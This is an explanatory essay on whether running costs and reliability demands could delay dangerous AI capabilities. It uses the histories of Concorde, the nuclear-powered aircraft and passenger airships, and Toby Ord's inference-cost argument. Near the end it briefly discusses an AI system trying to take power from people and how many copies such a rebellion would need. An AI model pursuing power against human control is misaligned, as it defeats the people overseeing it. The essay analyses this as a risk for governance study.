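# Technologies that worked but were not widely deployed, and whether cost can hold back dangerous AI

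## How a technology that works can fail on cost

A technology can work and still see little use because building or running it costs more than it brings in. *Economic filter* is a name for this tendency. The usual examples are Concorde, the nuclear-powered aircraft and the passenger airship. Some artificial intelligence systems can now do things that could cause severe harm, and the most capable systems can be expensive to run, so the expense may prevent some of that harm.

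Cost is only one of the things that can keep a working technology out of use. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on technologies that people delayed or gave up, attributes the end of the nuclear aircraft to worries about risk as well as cost. Some of its other cases had little to do with money. For centuries, nobody pursued mechanized sawmills in England because of a widespread and mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also warns that later observers misread the motives, often by assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked. So before drawing a lesson from any one case, it helps to know which parts of the cost calculation can make a project fail.

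### Four stages

A new technology passes through roughly four stages. First, somebody shows by calculation or in a laboratory that it is possible in principle. Then somebody builds a working prototype. Next, a few customers or a government put it into limited service. Finally, it comes into wide use as an ordinary choice for anyone buying something of that kind. *Deployment* means putting a technology to regular use, so it starts at the third stage, limited service.

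The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, uses a similar scheme. Its 2020 report *Clean Energy Innovation* lists four stages: prototype (a furnace that makes steel with hydrogen instead of coal), demonstration at full commercial size (equipment that captures carbon dioxide from cement plants), early adoption (electric cars), and maturity (hydropower turbines).

Cost can stop a technology at any of these points. An idea that is sound on paper may need a prototype that nobody will pay for. The next step after a good prototype may be a full-sized version, which costs far more and has no customers yet. A technology in limited service may lose money on every use, or depend on a subsidy that a later government withdraws. Even a widely used technology can lose its market to something cheaper.

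Moving from limited service to wide use seems to be especially hard. According to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), about 115 of the 640 energy technologies the agency tracks are on the market but not in real use, and almost 80 of those had been on sale for more than five years. Around 40 percent of the technologies that had not reached the market in 2020 moved up at least one step by 2025, compared with only 20 percent of those already on the market. The agency says that cost and market barriers can displace technical ones at this stage, but it also blames cautious regulators and landlords who would have to pay for improvements that benefit their tenants, so not all of the 115 stalled because of cost.

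The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the stages a little differently for AI. Invention is a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption and diffusion come later, as people and firms decide to use the product and change how they work. The essay claims that AI affects the economy through these later steps, and that each has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

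### Fixed cost and marginal cost

The *fixed cost* of a technology is what someone spends once to create it, including design, testing and building the factory. Its *marginal cost* is what each further use adds, such as fuel, wages or electricity. Many uses can share the fixed cost, but each one incurs its own marginal cost.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking by eye that the ingredients are good. A camera with suitable software could do the checking, but it would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. The bakery is below what the paper calls the minimum viable scale, the point at which the fixed cost is spread over enough work that the machine's average cost matches the human's.

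*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, modeled 420 visual tasks across the US economy. It estimated how much of the visual work that computers could technically do would be worth automating, measured by the pay that goes to that work. The share was 10.8 percent if every firm had to develop its own system, and 99.6 percent if the whole economy shared one system for each task. Only the number of users differed between the two cases, not the technology. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they come from a model, and the 2024 paper had put the firm-by-firm share at 23 percent, but the gap between the two cases is very large.

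### The deployment condition

All of this fits into one line. Using a technology makes sense when

p·v − (1 − p)·L − c − F/N > A

Here p is the chance that one use succeeds, v is the value of a success, and L is the loss from a failure. The cost of each use is c, and F is the fixed cost, shared across N uses. A is the value of the best alternative, which may be an older technology, a human worker, or doing nothing. The technology is worth using if the expected gain from one use, minus the expected loss, the cost of that use and its share of the fixed cost, is greater than A.

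Suppose a water company wants a robot that crawls through pipes looking for cracks. Each completed survey is worth $10,000. Each run costs $2,000 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. Otherwise the robot gets stuck, and digging it out costs $20,000. Developing the robot costs $10 million, and the company expects to make 5,000 runs. The company could instead pay a crew $7,000 per survey to dig down and look, which leaves a net value of $3,000.

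The robot costs less than the alternative if everything goes as planned. Each of the other rows in the table changes one part of the plan, and any one of these changes is enough to make the project fail.

| What changes | p·v | (1 − p)·L | c | F/N | Net value | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the plan) | $9,500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | **$4,500** | $3,000 |
| The robot succeeds only 85% of the time | $8,500 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | **$1,500** | $3,000 |
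| Its pictures are blurry, so a survey is worth $8,000 | $7,600 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | **$2,600** | $3,000 |
| A stuck robot bursts the pipe, a $60,000 loss | $9,500 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | **$2,500** | $3,000 |
| Each run costs $4,000 | $9,500 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | **$2,500** | $3,000 |
| Development costs $20 million | $9,500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | **$2,500** | $3,000 |
| The company needs only 2,000 runs | $9,500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | **$1,500** | $3,000 |
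| The crew cuts its price to $5,000 | $9,500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | **$4,500** | $5,000 |

If the other numbers are as planned, the robot must work nine times out of ten (p = 90 percent) just to match the diggers on cost. Li and colleagues argue that for AI systems, going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. A developer who tries to raise p may therefore also raise F or c.

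When failure is harmless and easy to spot, L is close to zero, and the user can try again. The relevant measure is then the *cost per success*, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If each attempt costs $5 and has a 10 percent chance of working, a success costs $50 on average.

The answer also depends on when the company calculates it. Once the company has spent the $10 million, it can't recover the money, so F/N no longer affects whether it should carry on. In the row with only 2,000 runs, the company should not have built the robot. But once the robot exists, each further run is worth $6,500, compared with $3,000 for the crew, so the company should keep using it.

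Whether the condition holds also depends on who is deciding, because the values and losses in it are the decider's own. L includes damage to other people only if the decider has to pay for it or cares about it.

### What an AI model costs to train and to run

The AI models behind chatbots are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training determines these parameters, mostly by having the model predict enormous quantities of text and adjusting them to improve the predictions. *Inference* is running the trained model to get an answer or carry out a task, and the *inference cost* is the cost of computing for one task. The cost of training is part of F, and the inference cost is part of c.

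Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of training the leading models had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years, and projected that the largest would cost more than a billion dollars to train by 2027. These figures understate the fixed cost, because a company first pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

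A single answer, by contrast, is cheap. Ord (2025) gives round numbers for models of the GPT-4 generation in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Such a model trains on about ten trillion tokens (a token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one) and generates about a thousand tokens per answer. The computing in both cases is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters, so one answer takes about a ten-billionth of the computing used in the initial training. A model has to give about ten billion answers before running it has used more computing than training it did, and commercial models apparently tend to pass that point.

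Customers mostly see this as a price per token. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that its GPT-6 Astra model reads and $50 per million that it writes. On the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, another of the strongest public models in late 2026, the prices are $8 and $40. At that rate a thousand-token answer costs four cents, plus a little for reading the question. (A price is not quite a cost. It normally includes some margin toward the developer's fixed costs, so part of one party's F turns up in another party's c.)

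Two developments have raised the cost of a task, even as the price of any given level of performance has fallen. One is the reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. More steps often give better results on hard problems, up to a point, so users can pay for more inference to get better performance. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

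The other development is the agent, a model that works through a task in many rounds, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In each round the model typically rereads the whole record of the task. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, then after 100 rounds the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about ten million. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software repair problems and found that these tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Most of the cost came from reading, even though providers steeply discount text the model has already seen. Users pay for failed runs too, and spending more did not reliably lead to success. When an agent tried the same problem several times, its accuracy tended to level off at middling cost, and the expensive runs often involved opening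 and editing the same files repeatedly.

This is why the price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a job. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, now reports cost per task, which is the total cost of running its tests divided by the number of tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents on long AI research problems, the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the best score, 0.790, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per task. These figures leave out the discount for repeated text, so the real bills would have been lower.

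Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that inference is a cost per use, so unlike the cost of training, it does not fall per user as more users arrive.

### Dangerous capabilities and the dispute about cost

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm. Anthropic says it puts safeguards on Fable 5.2 because people could otherwise misuse the model to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Another example would be large-scale fraud, with a deception tailored to each of a million victims. The deployment condition looks very different for fraud than for a weapon, because fraud involves a huge number of attempts that are each worth little, while a weapon may involve only a handful of tasks that somebody values enormously.

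There are broadly three views on whether running costs, demands for reliability and the economics of operating a system could delay or prevent the use of such capabilities.

- The barrier is real: the most capable systems will cost so much to run, and will need to be so reliable, that many dangerous uses will not be worth it.
- The barrier is temporary: the cost of any given capability falls so quickly that expense buys a short delay at most.
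- The barrier is illusory: people who intend harm may need only a few successes and can put up with many failures, so the costs that stop a business do not stop them.

Four questions divide these views, and each concerns different terms of the condition.

1. Are the most capable AI agents becoming more expensive relative to people? This compares c with the human alternative, usually as a *cost ratio*: the inference cost of a task divided by what a person would charge for it.
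2. How reliable must a harmful system be? That depends on p and L, and on whether the attacker can simply try again.
3. What do harmful tasks cost with AI, and when do they pay? Here v matters as much as c, and v need not be money.
4. Do AI companies leave working systems unused because of cost? If they do, the filter may act before anyone outside the company has the chance to misuse the system.

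## The historical record: Concorde, the nuclear aircraft and the airship

Cost played a different role in the histories of Concorde, the nuclear-powered aircraft and the passenger airship, though all three have a reputation as expensive failures. Concorde carried paying passengers for 27 years, while the nuclear aircraft never flew on nuclear power. Airships carried paying passengers before the First World War and later lost their market.

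### Concorde

Britain and France jointly developed Concorde, an airliner for about 100 passengers that cruised at twice the speed of sound and more than halved the time of an Atlantic crossing.

Flying that fast is expensive because supersonic designs have about half the lift-to-drag ratio of ordinary airliners, meaning they get half as much lift for each unit of air resistance. A supersonic aircraft therefore needs roughly twice the thrust of an ordinary airliner of the same weight, and it burns more fuel. The British committee that studied the idea in the late 1950s knew this, but it concluded that the overall economics would be about the same as for existing airliners, because faster aircraft can make more trips in a week and an airline would need fewer of them. That could only be true while fuel made up a small part of an airline's costs.

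When the plans for Concorde reached the cabinet, the British Treasury argued that the government would see no financial return and that the aircraft industry had a record of underestimating costs. An independent committee spent the summer of 1962 on the question and also thought a direct economic gain unlikely, though it worried that Britain would lose its place in the market if everyone else went supersonic.

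The main reason for going ahead was diplomatic. Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community, and building an airliner with France might help. The two governments signed a treaty in November 1962, which at Britain's request included heavy penalties for canceling. President de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application two months later, but the treaty remained in force. In the deployment condition, the treaty had lowered A, the value of the best alternative, because canceling would now cost money too.

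Concorde went badly over budget, but by less than the usual figures suggest. The usual comparison is between an estimate of £70 million in 1962 and a cost of £1.5 to £2.1 billion by 1976, which is 21 to 30 times as much, but a good part of that increase is inflation. In 2025 money, the estimate was about £1.8 billion and the later cost was £12 billion to £17 billion, or seven to nine times as much. The original estimate is also uncertain, because the plans that went to the cabinet put development at £150 million. Measured against that figure, the real cost was between three and four and a half times the estimate.

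Concorde's manufacturers forecast a market of 350 aircraft. When Concorde first flew, in March 1969, 16 airlines held options on 74. The manufacturers built 20, including prototypes and test aircraft. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, put them into regular service, with seven each.

Most of Concorde's potential customers dropped out before the oil crisis, so the crisis doesn't explain the lost sales very well, though people often blame it. Apart from the two national carriers, 14 airlines had held options, and 12 of them had given those up by June 1973, four months before the oil embargo. Pan Am and TWA both dropped out on 31 January. By then the airlines had the Boeing 747, which used much less fuel per passenger. With every seat full, Concorde got 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon, compared with 33.3 for the older Boeing 707 and 46.4 for the 747, so a Concorde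 passenger used about three times as much fuel as a 747 passenger. Higher oil prices later increased the difference in fuel costs.

The other limit was noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, heard on the ground as a loud bang, and the United States, India and Malaysia refused to let Concorde fly supersonically over their land (some later relaxed the rule). That left ocean crossings, mainly from London and Paris to New York and Washington. The noise rules also raised the cost per aircraft, because fewer routes meant that the development cost was spread over fewer aircraft.

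The two governments never got their development money back. But by 1976 that money had already been spent, like the water company's $10 million, so it was no longer a reason not to fly the aircraft. Service began that January. British Airways bought out the British government's interest in 1984 for £16.5 million, and by most accounts it made an operating profit on Concorde after that. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people and grounded the fleet for more than a year, and the airlines retired the aircraft in October 2003, two years after flights resumed. Cost limited how widely Concorde was used, but it did not prevent deployment.

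### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The attraction of a nuclear aircraft was endurance. A nuclear-powered bomber could stay in the air for days with missiles on board and approach its target from any direction. The last engine under development in the American program was supposed to run for 1,000 hours before refueling, enough for about 500,000 miles.

In an ordinary jet engine, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot air rushes out the back. General Electric's design heated the air by sending it through a reactor core instead. Pratt & Whitney, the other engine contractor, worked on a version in which liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to the engine. This could have allowed a smaller reactor with a lighter shield, but it required pumps, pipes and materials that nobody had tried in an aircraft.

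Stoffel (2000), in the student paper *Dreams of Nuclear Flight*, recounts that a B-36 bomber flew with a live reactor on board between 1955 and 1957. The reactor was there so that researchers could measure radiation, and it did not power the engines. These flights may be one reason it is easy to get the mistaken impression that the United States had a working nuclear aircraft and gave it up.

In 1963 the GAO, which audits government spending for Congress, found that the Air Force, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission had spent $1.04 billion on the nuclear aircraft program over 15 years. They had run jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests, but nobody had built a prototype airplane, and no airplane had ever flown on nuclear power.

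General Electric first ran a turbojet on nuclear heat alone in a ground test in January 1956, according to the company's summary of its work, *Comprehensive Technical Report General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962). The reactor ran for about 150 hours at high power. A later one, closer to the shape an aircraft would need, drove two engines at once and ran for 126 hours. The company planned to test a prototype engine on the ground in late 1962 and predicted a test flight in 1963 and a military prototype in the air by 1965.

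Flying would have been harder, because the crew needed heavy shielding and the reactor could only get so hot before its materials failed, which limited the thrust and therefore the speed. *A Brief Case History of the Air Force Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Gasser, 2023) is an account from the early 1960s by Clyde Gasser, an Air Force colonel who worked on the program from its first years. He wrote that Air Force planners kept raising the speed they wanted from new bombers, and the reactor could not meet those demands. Gasser was convinced that the final design would have flown, "even though possibly not competitively," and agreed with the decision to cancel it.

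The goals also kept changing. The GAO counted eight sets of objectives between 1952 and 1961, ranging from basic research to a crash program for a bomber. One result was an $8 million building in Idaho that was meant for testing flight engines but by late 1962 had been used only for storage.

By 1959 officials disagreed openly about the nuclear aircraft. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers thought reactors were good enough for an experimental aircraft, and the Air Force's chief of staff wanted to fly one early. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw "considerable military potential" but could not say what the military needed the aircraft for. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, thought that after $900 million the program was still at least four years from an engine "which can just barely fly," and that nothing useful could come of it before about 1970. An assistant secretary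 of the Air Force told Congress that budgets had also played a substantial part in the decision not to start a flight program.

The nuclear aircraft program ended in March 1961. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, President Kennedy (1961) judged that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote." Canceling would save $35 million in the next year's defense budget and avoid spending at least $1 billion more just to reach a first experimental flight.

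Cost was only part of the reason for that decision. The government could afford bombers, but it considered missiles a better use of the money. In the same message, Kennedy asked Congress to raise defense spending by $650 million. He wanted ten more submarines to carry Polaris missiles, and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, which sit in protected silos. A missile could reach its target far faster than a bomber, and an enemy would find it much harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Kennedy used the same argument against the B-70, a bomber that burned ordinary fuel and was meant to fly at three times the speed of sound. He cut the program back to a few prototypes because missiles would do the job for much less money.

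General Electric gave a different reason for the cancellation. Thornton and Rothstein wrote that the program ended mainly because the military had no specific requirement for a slow aircraft with very long endurance. A contractor naturally prefers this explanation, since it blames the customer rather than the engine. But it fits what the Joint Chiefs had said in 1959 and is compatible with what Kennedy wrote. An aircraft with no clear use has a low value v, one that may never work properly has a low chance of success p, and the missing billion is part of F, so all three counted against the program at the same time.

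Missiles and poor performance probably did more to end the nuclear aircraft program than its price did. If the remaining work had cost $300 million instead of $1 billion, the program would still have produced an aircraft that could barely fly, at a time when long-range missiles existed. If those missiles had proved impossible, the program would probably have continued, because it had powerful supporters in Congress and had already survived 15 years of disappointment.

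The role of fear of radiation is harder to assess. The Verfassungsblog essay cites risk as well as cost, while the passage on the aircraft in the 1961 message does not mention safety. But safety concerns had already made the program more difficult. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to allow test flights from its Idaho site, and one review group thought they would have to be flown from the coast or an island. There was never a flight program, but this would have made one more expensive.

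In any case, the nuclear aircraft is a poor example of a finished technology that was too expensive to use. It stopped at the second of the four stages, before anyone had a working prototype. (Work on Project Pluto, an unmanned missile with a nuclear ramjet, continued separately.)

### The passenger airship

An airship floats on a lighter-than-air gas and needs its engines only to push it along, so it can carry a load a long way on little fuel. The German company DELAG had made more than 1,500 airship flights by 1914 without killing a passenger. In the late 1920s airships could carry paying passengers across an ocean, which airplanes could not yet do. The *Graf Zeppelin*, operated by DELAG's successor, flew over a million miles between 1928 and 1937 and ran a regular service to Brazil.

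These ships were expensive to run. The *Graf Zeppelin* needed a crew of about 36 to carry 24 passengers. The *Hindenburg*, which followed it, was 245 meters long and needed a hangar big enough to hold it. Landing it in New Jersey took more than 200 people on the ground. A one-way ticket across the North Atlantic cost $400 in 1936. There were enough rich passengers to fill many of the cabins at that price, but hardly enough for a large fleet.

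The lifting gas was another problem for airships. Hydrogen is cheap but flammable. Helium does not burn, but in the 1930s nearly all of it came from the United States, which restricted exports. Helium also lifts about 7 percent less than hydrogen. Because the ship itself weighs the same with either gas, the whole loss comes out of the fuel, passengers and freight, so their combined weight has to fall by more than 7 percent.

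The *Hindenburg*'s designers had planned to use helium but could not get it, so they used hydrogen. In May 1937 the ship caught fire while landing, and 36 people died. Congress then relaxed the export rules, but Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, refused to release helium to Germany because he feared the Nazi government would use it for war. The German company had a new ship ready by 1938 and would have paid for the helium.

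Airships filled with helium were also dangerous. The US Navy commissioned four large rigid airships in the 1920s and 1930s, flew all of them on helium, and lost three in bad weather. The worst accident, the loss of the *Akron* in 1933, killed 73 people. Britain had already given up on large airships after the R101 crashed in France in 1930, killing 48.

Meanwhile, airplanes got better. In 1939 Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in flying boats. The one-way fare was $375, less than the *Hindenburg* had charged, and the trip was faster. Military airships lasted longer because they were well suited to looking for submarines. The US Navy used more than 100 blimps, which have no rigid frame, for this during the Second World War, and kept some in service until 1962.

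Cost was probably only one of the reasons passenger airships went out of use. High running costs kept the business small, but the accidents, the helium rules and the arrival of a faster competitor all came within about ten years, and any one of these might have been enough to end it.

### Attempts at revival

In late 2026, no airline flies supersonic passengers. The best-known company trying to change this is Boom Supersonic, which flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 and is developing an airliner called Overture for 60 to 80 people. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the noise rule that had banned civil supersonic flight over land since 1973. NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a long, thin shape that should turn the sonic boom into a soft thump.

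If the ban ends, there will be more routes, so the development cost will be spread over more aircraft. The drag of a supersonic wing will still add to fuel costs. Boom has also looked for other customers to help cover its fixed costs. In December 2025 it announced that it would sell a version of its engine as a power generator for data centers.

Airships have made less progress. LTA Research, which Google co-founder Sergey Brin finances, has been test-flying a helium airship about 120 meters long in California. Much smaller Zeppelins take tourists sightseeing in Germany, but there is no regular airship line for passengers or freight.

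### How often people hold a technology back

Three cases are not much to generalize from. The Verfassungsblog essay draws on a much larger collection of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In an online comment about the project, Maas put the list at about 160 candidate cases and said many still needed much more analysis.

Cost plays a surprisingly small part in the essay's examples. The essay sorts the abandoned technologies into ten groups and explicitly names cost as a cause for only one, the nuclear aircraft. Treaties ended American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War. France abandoned its hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among officials. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or started came to nothing, for various reasons. The essay does acknowledge that some projects ended because people thought they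 were too expensive or duplicated something else.

It also argues that any such list is probably too short, because people remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed to stop them, while weapons that nobody built are recorded briefly or not at all.

Still, some abandoned technologies may never have been workable. One commenter on the essay asked whether culture had really held back some of its examples, or whether the engineering and economics of the time had, and singled out electric cars as a suspicious case. The essay says that electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that the batteries were poor. Between 1990 and 2020 alone, the energy that a battery could store for its size or weight rose about fivefold, and it is hard to believe that ideas about masculinity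 had nearly as large an effect. The reply is that the cultural and technical causes can't really be separated. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made short trips and did not need cranking by hand, and if buyers had cared more about exhaust fumes, more money might have gone into batteries.

This reply has some merit, but later events favor the objection. Electric cars came back when batteries improved, and selling them did not require a new idea of manliness. The nuclear aircraft also supports the objection, since its engine was too weak for what the Air Force wanted. Later events are often more useful evidence than the reasons people gave at the time. If a technology returns once it becomes cheaper or better, cost or quality probably held it back. If the people who canceled a technology immediately spent more on something else, as the US government did in 1961, they were probably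 not short of money.

The essay also suggests that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also seems to have helped if a single institution controlled the work, and if the public disliked the idea. The essay describes these features as weak or absent in AI.

The nuclear aircraft program ran on government money for 15 years without a single sale, and one president could end it with a paragraph in a budget message. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next, and they have competitors in several countries. Expense alone is therefore less likely to stop the development of more capable systems, though people may still find those systems not worth running for some purposes.

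### Technologies that concern held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, has looked for roughly the opposite kind of case. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody held back from a technology that seemed well worth its cost to them, because it would harm others. Either the decider cared about that harm, and so counted it in L, or regulators and the public made sure that ignoring it would hurt the decider too.

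AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three examples that the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what each was worth. One is geoengineering, which here mostly means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Another is nuclear power in countries that banned or restricted it. The last is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

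Geoengineering is the clearest contrast with Concorde. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Even if these numbers are off by a factor of 100, it would still be a bargain. Yet climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials would not have been expensive either, and might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. The first challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

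Nuclear power is harder to classify, because concern about safety raised its cost. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build in the United States. A power company that gives up on a reactor can truthfully say that it cost too much. But if the estimate is right, most of the expense came from safety rules, and public fear had a lot to do with how strict those rules were. Giving up on the reactor can therefore be counted as a failure on cost or, if one also considers the reasons for that cost, as a successful act of restraint.

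The effect can also reinforce itself, because a technology normally gets cheaper as people build more of it. When regulation and protests slowed the construction of nuclear plants from about 1970, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high price became another reason not to build them. (The author admits that the text sounds somewhat more confident than the author is.) Something similar happened on a smaller scale to Concorde, whose noise reduced the number of routes and so raised the development cost per aircraft.

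The main weakness of these cases is that it is often unclear who would have profited. Nuclear power saves lives by replacing coal, which pollutes the air, but nobody pays a power company for that. A vaccine maker might not have earned much more by finishing two months earlier. So these technologies may have been enormously valuable to the world but only modestly valuable to whoever had to decide, which would have left less temptation to resist. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion. The group lists airships among further plausible cases, which it has not investigated. They might belong there in part, given how much helium policy and accidents contributed to their decline.

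### Comparing the cases

The table compares how far each aircraft got, what cost did to it, who paid and what people used instead.

| | Concorde | Nuclear aircraft | Passenger airship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Furthest stage** | Limited service, for 27 years | Engine tests on the ground | Limited service, on and off from 1910 to 1937 |
| **What cost did** | Kept the airline fleet to 14 aircraft | Was one of several reasons to stop before a prototype | Kept the business small, so that accidents and competition could end it |
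| **Who paid** | British and French taxpayers for development, and passengers for at least part of the running costs | American taxpayers | Passengers, airship companies and governments |
| **Better alternative** | The Boeing 747 | Missiles | The flying boat, then the long-distance airliner |

In every case, something else did the same job better or more cheaply. An airline that turned down Concorde could still fly people to New York, and an air force without a nuclear-powered bomber could still threaten Moscow. So it makes little sense to ask whether a technology is expensive without also asking what people would do instead. Similarly, someone who wants to use AI to cause harm might use an expensive system if they couldn't hire anyone able and willing to do the work.

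Cost was also better at keeping numbers down than at preventing use altogether. Keeping numbers down helps when a technology's dangers grow with the number of copies. Someone who worries about nuclear waste, for example, probably thinks that two power plants are about twice as bad as one. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might be enough to put the whole world at risk. If so, limiting such systems to 14, the number of Concordes that entered service, would not be much protection.

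Finally, the outcome depended heavily on who was paying and what they wanted. The United States had its own supersonic airliner project, the Boeing 2707, which faced the same unfavorable physics and much the same market as Concorde. Congress stopped funding it in 1971, and Boeing never finished a prototype. Britain and France had signed a treaty, partly for reasons unrelated to selling airplanes, and they kept paying until Concorde was in service.

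## The view that running costs and reliability demands will hold back risky AI

Two main arguments support the view that the cost barrier is real. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that the most capable AI systems may be too expensive to run in large numbers, at least at first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will be slow to rely on AI where mistakes have serious consequences, however capable it becomes. In the deployment condition, Ord's argument is about c, the cost of each use, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is mostly about p, the chance of success, and L, the loss from a failure.

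The two arguments are independent. A hospital might refuse to let a cheap system choose treatments because it makes too many mistakes, and a company might reject a reliable system because a human costs less. Ord was writing mainly about how to govern AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about its effects on the economy, so applying either argument to dangerous uses requires some extra assumptions.

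### Two ways to make a model better

Until about 2024, AI companies improved their models mostly by using more computing for pre-training, the text-prediction stage of training. This computing grew about fivefold each year from 2020 to 2024. Then reports from the leading companies suggested that models much larger than GPT-4 were only modestly better, perhaps because the companies were running out of good text. At about the same time, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model whose answers improved when it used more computing for inference, the process of producing them.

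In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ord compares pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving the employee more time to do the job. Most people write a better report in 100 minutes than in ten, but the extra time costs money for every report, while the education only has to happen once.

In the appendix to the report, Ord compares how two ways of improving a model affect the cost of each answer. In the usual recipe for pre-training, ten times as much computing means about three times as much text and a model with about three times as many parameters, so each answer costs about three times as much. If the developer instead has the old model write ten times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs ten times as much. The improvement is about what the developer would get from three to ten times as much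 pre-training, though the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

In the interview, Ord gives the example of a model that would have needed 10,000 times as much pre-training as GPT-4. He says that if developers have to reach the same ability through inference, each use will cost 10,000 times as much as it would have otherwise, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

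The 10,000 figure is a round number. Based on the figures in the appendix, the larger model would cost about 100 times as much to run as GPT-4, while the inference route would cost between 10,000 and a few hundred million times as much. The gap between the two routes could therefore range from a factor of 100 to more than a million, though the gains from extra inference would probably level off long before the upper end. Even a factor of 100 would raise a running cost of $1 an hour to $100, which is more than most people earn in an hour.

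### Fewer copies

Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, which the company can then use to run the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated that these chips could run millions of copies at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Ord thinks the number of copies matters because it determines how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready.

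If a new ability takes 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. Suppose a company could otherwise have run a million copies of an AI at ten times human speed, doing the work of ten million people, roughly the workforce of the Netherlands. With 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips would do the work of 100,000 people. The company could still run a million copies, but each would work at a tenth of human speed.

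This would reassure anyone who worries that an AI system might try to take power from people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the world might not have enough computing power, at least in the early stages, to run as many copies of an AI system as a rebellion would need. A shortage of computing power matters much less for dangers that need only a few copies.

### More expensive than a person

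The price of the first human-level systems also affects how fast they spread. If they cost much less than human workers, companies can replace workers at a large profit and spend the profit on more chips to run more copies. If the systems cost more than the workers, a company loses money on each replacement, so this feedback loop doesn't start.

Ord thinks a shift to inference may at first make human-level AI cost more than the equivalent human labor. "Human-level" is vague, since AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Ord suggests taking one job at a time and asking whether the first system that does it better than a human will cost more or less than the human's wages.

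The system would still get cheaper. In the interview, Ord imagines the price falling from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, with new groups of customers at each step. The speed of the price cuts would determine how quickly the system entered society. Without the high running cost, society could change suddenly on the day the company released the system.

The interval would give people time to prepare. Policymakers could see what was coming. Ord's example is a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI for the United Nations General Assembly, which at $1 million an hour would cost $6 million, an amount governments could easily afford. Safety researchers could also study an expensive system before businesses had much use for it. Wiblin suggests they could try to find out what motivates it and how to make it pursue the goals people intend.

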